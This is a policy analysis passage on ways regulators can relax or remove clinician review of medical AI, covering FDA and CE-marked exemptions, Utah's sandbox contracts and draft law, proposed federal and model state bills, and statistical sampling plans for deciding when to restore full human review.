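A regulator that no longer thinks a review is worthwhile can relax the rule without repealing it, by exempting one task, accepting checks on a sample of cases, or suspending the rule for one company by contract. A legislature can go further by rewriting the rule or creating a new kind of licence. Smaller changes are usually easier to reverse because they leave most of the old arrangement in place.

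### Exempting one function

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, an AI system that screens people with diabetes for retinopathy (damage to the retina). Clinic staff photograph the patient's eyes, and no clinician has to interpret the pictures. The software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in a year. If the photographs are too poor, it gives no result.

Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested the system in ten primary care clinics. Among 819 patients, it detected 87.2% of those with more than mild retinopathy and correctly cleared 90.7% of the rest. A specialist reading centre determined the correct answers using better images than the software had.

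The exemption covers one disease, in adults not already diagnosed with it. An ophthalmologist examining the same eyes might notice glaucoma or a tumour, which the software does not look for. The narrow task makes liability simpler. The manufacturer, now called Digital Diagnostics, has said it accepts liability for the system's results and carries malpractice insurance.

Patients can gain a lot from an exemption like this. In a 2024 trial, Wolf and colleagues randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to either an AI eye exam during a clinic visit or a referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the AI group completed the exam, compared with 22% of those referred to a specialist, so without unsupervised AI most of these patients would likely have had no exam.

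But clinics were slow to adopt it. Wu and colleagues (2023) searched a large database of US insurance claims from 2018 to mid-2023 and found only about 15,000 claims for AI retinopathy screening, though tens of millions of Americans have diabetes. Use has probably grown since, and competing products have FDA clearance, but allowing clinics to drop a review doesn't guarantee that they will.

Europe has a similar exemption for chest X-rays. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained the CE mark, which medical devices need for sale in the European Union, for ChestLink. The system reports X-rays it classifies as normal and leaves the others to radiologists. Oxipit first has it analyse a hospital's old X-rays, then has staff check its reports on new ones. It reports alone only after both stages.

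This would save more work at clinics where more of the patients are healthy. Plesner and colleagues (2023) tested ChestLink on X-rays from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals. It flagged 99.1% of the abnormal X-rays, while the radiologists' original reports had identified about 72%. But its confidence was high enough to clear only 28% of the normal ones. Since most of these patients had something abnormal, the system could have correctly reported just 7.8% of all the X-rays by itself.

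A CE mark doesn't settle who pays for a wrong report, and national rules may still require a doctor to evaluate each X-ray. But the hospital can easily reverse the change by sending the normal X-rays back to its radiologists, who have kept reading the others.

### Checking a sample

Under sampled review, the system's outputs take effect at once and a professional checks a random selection afterwards, as Utah plans for the last phase of the Doctronic pilot. Sampled review can cover everything a service does, including the hard cases.

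A physician who checks one renewal in ten has not judged the other nine, so it would be unfair to hold that physician responsible for them. Either the company or the clinic has to be responsible for those cases, and the rule that permits sampling should specify which.

Setting the sample as a percentage instead of a number can make it too small to be useful. At the Doctronic pilot's pace of fewer than 67 completed renewals a month, 10% is six or seven cases. Even if one renewal in 20 were a mistake, a sample of seven would contain no mistakes about 70% of the time. At 10%, a service handling 83,000 renewals a month would have to check more than 8,000 of them, which is probably more than it needs.

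### Sandbox contracts

A regulatory sandbox suspends a rule for one company at a time. In Utah, this is done through a temporary contract between the company, the state's AI office and the agency that regulates the activity. Nonalgorithmic explains that the contract can reduce a fine or give the company time to correct a violation before any penalty, in return for regular audits. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* reports that the state agreed not to enforce its laws on unprofessional conduct against Doctronic as long as the company kept to the contract.

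Utah has used the method for several products. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* mentions an earlier agreement with ElizaChat for a mental health app that schools can offer to teenagers. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists current medical pilots by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI.

This is probably the easiest change to undo, because the rule remains law and applies again without a vote when the contract ends. The state's promise not to punish a company doesn't by itself stop a patient from suing the company, but the patient needs evidence. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) warns that without reliable audit trails and preserved decision logs, both patient protection and professional discipline suffer. The State of Utah slides acknowledge that there is no standard way to report near misses, bias or adverse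 events. If each company counts these differently, the state can't compare its pilots. Every contract should therefore require the same log.

A sandbox can also succeed without leading to a permanent change in the rule. Doctronic's contract can last at most two years. If the legislature has not acted by then, a service with an excellent record may have to stop or return to full review.

### Utah's draft law

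The draft that Utah published in November would give these contracts a permanent place in the regulation of clinical AI. It sorts systems by what they do before a clinician decides:

| Class | What the system does | Needs a sandbox contract? |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Drafts notes or suggests a diagnosis, but takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides | No |
| Directive | Takes a clinical action before a provider reviews it, under an approved written protocol | Yes |
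| Integrated autonomous | Diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review | Yes |

The same software could move between classes. Doctronic's system seems to be assistive now, since a physician authorises every renewal. It would become directive if physicians reviewed renewals only afterwards, and autonomous if they checked only a sample, because sampling is not meaningful review under the draft.

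The draft's liability terms would change more than its classes would. A clinician who acts on a wrong AI output would be presumed to have met the standard of care if the system showed nothing that could reasonably have revealed the error. Suppose a physician approves a renewal for a patient whose kidneys are failing. If the system displayed nothing unusual, the presumption would protect the physician unless the patient's lawyer showed that a reasonable physician would have caught the problem anyway. It would not help if an abnormal blood test was on the screen. The presumption would not protect the hospital or the developer.

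This presumption fairly answers the worry that clinicians take the blame for faults they can't see. But as Nonalgorithmic describes it, the presumption covers clinicians who act on a wrong output, not those who wrongly reject a correct one. Jurors already tend to punish radiologists for overruling a correct AI. Protecting clinicians only when they follow the system could make them even less willing to disagree with it, and so make their review less useful.

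If a system acts before any review, patients could sue whoever controls it for malpractice. Nonalgorithmic counts the developer as a controller, along with anyone else who can, formally or in practice, deploy, set up, direct, limit or switch off the system. Each defendant could have to pay the whole award, so blaming each other could not leave the patient unpaid. No sandbox contract could waive malpractice liability.

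Small hospitals could end up paying for that protection. If a developer went bankrupt, a hospital that had only switched the system on might have to pay the entire award. Counting the ability to disable a system as control might also discourage a clinic from asking for a stop button. The legislature could avoid this by exempting people whose only power is to stop the system.

Other provisions would help a hospital restore review quickly. For each AI tool, the hospital would have to record the version, the class, the patients, who may act on the output, and when a clinician must review or overrule it. It would also have to record whom to tell about a failure and who responds to legal claims. It could not make using the tool a condition of employment. The state would enforce these duties through the hospital's own licence.

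### Two proposals in Congress

The PATIENT AI Act is a discussion draft from Bill Cassidy, who chairs the Senate's health committee. The committee announced it on 29 October and took comments until 1 December. According to Nonalgorithmic, the draft would have Medicare test paying for AI that performs a clinical function on its own. This would address one reason hospitals keep a physician's signature, but payment alone would not let software do work that state law reserves for a licensed person.

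The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, introduced by Representative David Schweikert, would let an AI system count as a prescriber under federal drug law if a state authorised it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised it. The House referred the bill to committee in January 2025, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. The bill has no rules on liability or monitoring, so patients would depend on the state and the FDA for both.

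### Licensing a company or authorising a function

The most ambitious route is to license AI itself. *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill from the Cicero Institute, would let a state license a company to provide medical services through AI, including diagnosis and prescribing with no human review of individual cases. The institute is a policy group founded by Joe Lonsdale, who also co-founded the software company Palantir. ALEC has posted the act as a draft, which becomes official model policy only if the legislators on its board approve it.

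Under version 2.0, published in August, an application goes through these steps:

1. The state has 30 days to check that the application is complete, and then 90 days to decide. A full ethics review can add 30 days.
2. If the state misses the deadline, the company automatically gets a provisional licence by swearing that it meets the requirements on insurance, safety and reporting. This licence lasts 90 days or until the state decides, whichever comes first.
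3. An ordinary provisional licence lasts at least two years, although a company can apply to finish early. During this period the state may limit the company to certain regions, conditions or numbers of patients, or require physicians to confirm a set number of decisions.
4. The company receives a full licence if the state finds that its system performs at least as well as a reasonably prudent human provider.

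The automatic licence is a much smaller concession than two years of unsupervised practice, but in 90 days a service with 1,000 patients a day could still treat 90,000 people before the state had decided whether it was safe. A better penalty for a slow regulator would be to refund the fee or let the company start with a physician checking every case.

Limits on regions and patient numbers also have a wide exception for consenting patients who live in areas short of clinicians, have a severe illness or several chronic ones, or can't see a suitable clinician in reasonable time. A physician must refer them or confirm that they qualify. These patients have the most to gain from the service, but a mistake would also be especially dangerous for many of them.

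The act makes it harder to restore human review than to remove it. Any general rule that materially restricts AI providers would need the votes of two thirds of an advisory board, while relaxing a rule requires no such majority. A restriction would also need written findings that it addresses a risk to patients in the least restrictive way. The governor appoints all nine board members: four licensed clinicians, one member of the public and four experts in fields such as AI, ethics and health administration. Two thirds is six votes, so the clinicians and the public member could not pass a restriction without at least one of the experts.

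The two-thirds requirement is meant to stop a profession from protecting its income, which is a real danger. But a regulator that found a fault common to several systems would also need six votes to require physicians to review them all. The regulator could still suspend one company's licence if that company's results got worse.

The act is clearer on liability than Doctronic's present terms. It establishes a provider-patient relationship whenever a patient reasonably relies on the service, and it requires malpractice insurance. For companies in the sandbox that substantially comply with it, the act caps damages for harms such as pain and suffering, but not for financial losses or gross negligence. It gives $3 million in total as an example of adequate insurance, though the amount must reflect the number of patients. If one fault injured 830 people, as in the earlier example, $3 million would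 be about $3,600 each.

Each company must also name a physician as medical director, but that role alone would not make the physician liable for the AI's outputs. This avoids making the physician a scapegoat, but it may also mean that no individual's licence is at risk when the system harms someone.

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of US physicians, published a framework in October that takes a different approach. Vaidya (2026), in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*, describes its four questions about which tasks an AI agent may perform, in what situations, and who is accountable. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), an AI system would gain clinical authority only on good evidence and keep it only while it continued to perform well. The AMA calls this permission "licensure", but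 a footnote limits the term to a specific clinical role and distinguishes it from a doctor's licence.

*Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026) reported that the AMA followed this with a paper on liability at the end of October. Each party's responsibility would depend on its authority, access to information and ability to prevent harm. Developers would be responsible for the AI's design, health systems for how they use it, and physicians for the judgement they can meaningfully exercise. A physician with 72 seconds per case would therefore be responsible for less than one with time to read the record.

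| | Cicero act | AMA framework |
|---|---|---|
| What the state would authorise | A company, as a health care provider | An AI system, for a defined function |
| Main burden of proof | On the regulator that wants to restrict AI providers | On those who want the system to have clinical authority |
| Who answers for harm | Mainly the licensed company | Developer, health system and physician, according to what each controls |
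| Legal force | None until a state passes it | None, since the AMA is a professional association |

The word "provider" makes the two sound more different than they are, since Cicero's licence would also cover only acts that match the system's tested specifications and intended use. They differ more in who must prove their case and who may intervene. The Cicero act would stop other licensing boards from restricting the use of a licensed AI service.

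Authorising a function is the better basis for a change that may have to be undone, because a regulator can withdraw permission to renew blood thinners without closing the whole service. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, show how this could work. They classify each combination of task and action, in the workflow where it takes place, on a five-level scale:

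- A0: the system provides information;
- A1: it gives advice;
- A2: it prepares an action, such as an order, which a person must approve;
- A3: it acts within set limits without approval of each case;
- A4: it manages care and adapts as it goes.

Case-by-case sign-off ends between A2 and A3. If the evidence gets worse, a hospital can move one action back to A2 without changing the others. Liu and Liu stress that higher levels are optional, so a good system may reasonably stay at A1 or A2.

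But functions can be hard to separate. A patient who asks for a renewal may mention chest pain, and a system authorised only to renew prescriptions still has to recognise the danger. Each authorisation should therefore specify when the system must hand the patient over, and to whom. A state could combine this approach with Cicero's insurance requirements and deadlines, and drop the two-thirds rule.

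### An AI law firm in England

One firm in England uses AI to do professional work under existing rules. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which covers England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law, which uses AI to help businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000. Its system can handle a claim from the first reminder letter to the documents for a small claims trial.

The regulator still holds named solicitors responsible for everything the system produces, and the firm must carry the same kind of insurance as other law firms. The client has to approve each step, and the system may not propose case law, because language models sometimes invent it. At launch, co-founder Philip Young was checking every output himself and planned to check only a sample later.

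This arrangement separates two things that a physician's signature usually combines, taking responsibility for the work and reading all of it. Young is a much less likely scapegoat than a hurried employee, because he helped to create the system and can stop using it. The weak point is that the client's approval offers little protection to a debtor who receives a mistaken claim, because the debtor is not the firm's client. If the debtor doesn't respond, the only remaining check may be a court's review, and the Los Angeles default judgments show how poor that review can be.

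### A monitoring plan

Any of these routes needs a rule, written in advance, for when to restore review. Suppose an AI system handles 20,000 prescription renewals a month without review, and the regulator has decided that no more than 1% may contain an error. Physicians check a random sample of 1,000. At a 1% error rate, they should find about 10 errors, but chance will often produce a few more or fewer, so full review resumes only if they find 16 or more.

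If m is the expected number of errors, the chance of finding exactly k is approximately

e^(−m) × m^k / k!,

where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. Adding up the results for k from 0 to 15 and subtracting the total from 1 gives the chance of an alarm:

| True error rate | Errors expected in 1,000 checks | Chance of finding 16 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5 | Less than 0.01% |
| 1% | 10 | 5% |
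| 1.5% | 15 | 43% |
| 2% | 20 | 84% |
| 3% | 30 | 99.8% |

A system exactly at the limit would therefore set off a false alarm in about one month in 20, and would have a 45% chance of setting off at least one in a year. A system with half the permitted error rate would almost never set one off. If the error rate doubled to 2%, the plan would probably detect it in the first month, and would miss it two months in a row only about 2% of the time. Each month at the doubled rate would add about 200 errors.

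The plan's strength depends much more on the number of cases checked than on the share checked. Checking 1,000 cases out of 200,000 would protect almost as well against a doubled rate, although each month's delay would expose ten times as many patients.

A month is too long to wait if a bad update makes one output in five wrong. The physicians can spread their checks over the month, at about 33 a day, and stop the system if they find four errors in one day. They would catch this fault on its first day about 92% of the time. At the normal 1% error rate, the daily rule would cause a false alarm about once every eight years.

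These figures hold only if the physicians notice every error. If they notice only 60%, they will find about 12 errors when the true rate is 2%, and the chance of reaching 16 falls from 84% to 16%. The service can measure the share they notice by mixing known errors into the sample without telling the physicians which they are. If the share is 60%, lowering the trigger to 11 keeps the false alarm rate at around 4% and raises the chance of detecting a doubled error rate to 65%. Larger samples or better working conditions for the physicians would raise that chance further.

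An overall limit can also hide a problem in a small group. If blood thinners make up 5% of renewals and their error rate rises from 1% to 5%, the expected number of errors in the whole sample rises only from 10 to 12, and the plan would usually miss the change. Riskier drugs need their own samples and limits. For some of them, physicians might have to check every renewal.

Restoring full review after an alarm can raise the error rate if the reviewers are weak. If the system's error rate had doubled to 2%, the invented reviewer described earlier, who catches 40% of errors and spoils 2% of correct outputs, would raise it to about 3.2%. A reviewer as good as the clinicians in the Beijing knee study, who caught 67% of errors and spoiled 0.7% of correct outputs, would lower it to about 1.3%. A service with weak reviewers should stop using the software or return to its previous version, and should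 write this into its plan before the alarm goes off.

### New versions, expiry dates and published results

When an update materially changes the system's decisions, physicians could review the first 300 outputs before they take effect. If they found no errors, the rule of three would give a 95% upper confidence bound of 1% on the error rate, and sampling could resume. The service should also keep the old version ready to use.

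The Cicero act would require companies to keep a record of every version for two years, so that investigators could replay a past decision. But it exempts components the company cannot access, and gives general-purpose language models as an example. If a supplier changed its model, the record might be missing the part that caused the error. A company that can't keep a copy of the model could at least save each input and output, and record the date of every change the supplier announces.

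Old staffing rules lasted for decades partly because keeping them required no decision, and a permission to skip review can become permanent in the same way. An expiry date helps prevent this. If the permission ends after two years unless the regulator renews it, the company also has a reason to keep producing evidence. The regulator should decide about six months before the expiry date, so that patients don't suddenly lose the service because an official was late.

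Outsiders need the results to question that decision. A useful monthly report would give, for each software version and major patient group, the numbers of cases handled, checked and passed to a person, the errors found, and any known injuries. It would also explain how the company calculates its figures, since Doctronic's pilot produced agreement rates of both 91% and 97%. The Cicero act requires companies to send the state annual performance reports, but it does not expressly require anyone to publish them.

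Information about the predictive tools in health record systems is about to become harder to obtain. Nonalgorithmic reports that from 28 December a federal rule will no longer require certified systems to disclose how these tools were built and how well they perform. Utah's draft would have hospitals obtain this information before using a tool, but a small hospital may have little power to make a large supplier provide it.

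### Keeping enough reviewers

A service can restore full review only if it has enough physicians to do it. If a proper check takes five minutes, reviewing 20,000 renewals a month takes about 1,670 hours, or 11 physicians working 150 hours each. Checking a sample of 1,000 takes 83 hours, about half of one physician's time. After a year of sampling, a service might reasonably have kept only one reviewer, who could check just 9% of the renewals if full review had to return.

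The service could share the sampling among 11 physicians who spend most of their time treating patients, rather than employ ten to wait for an alarm. Each would check about 90 renewals a month, which would take less than eight hours and keep them familiar with the work. If the alarm went off, they could move to full review, although their other patients would have to wait longer. The service could limit these delays by reviewing the riskiest drugs first and accepting fewer new requests. In Utah, pharmacists' emergency refills would also give many patients another 30 days.

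The Cicero act requires a company to plan for closing or losing its licence. The company must transfer patients' data within 72 hours and keep insurance for later claims. These are sensible protections, but they don't provide a clinician to take over the patients' care. A regulator could also require the company to name clinicians who would do this and confirm each year that they are still available.

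The surest test of whether a service can return to full review is to restore it for one week a year. If renewals pile up, the service has too few reviewers and should hire more or handle fewer cases. If other experts later check a sample of the physicians' decisions from that week, the service can also estimate how many errors the physicians catch and how many correct renewals they refuse.
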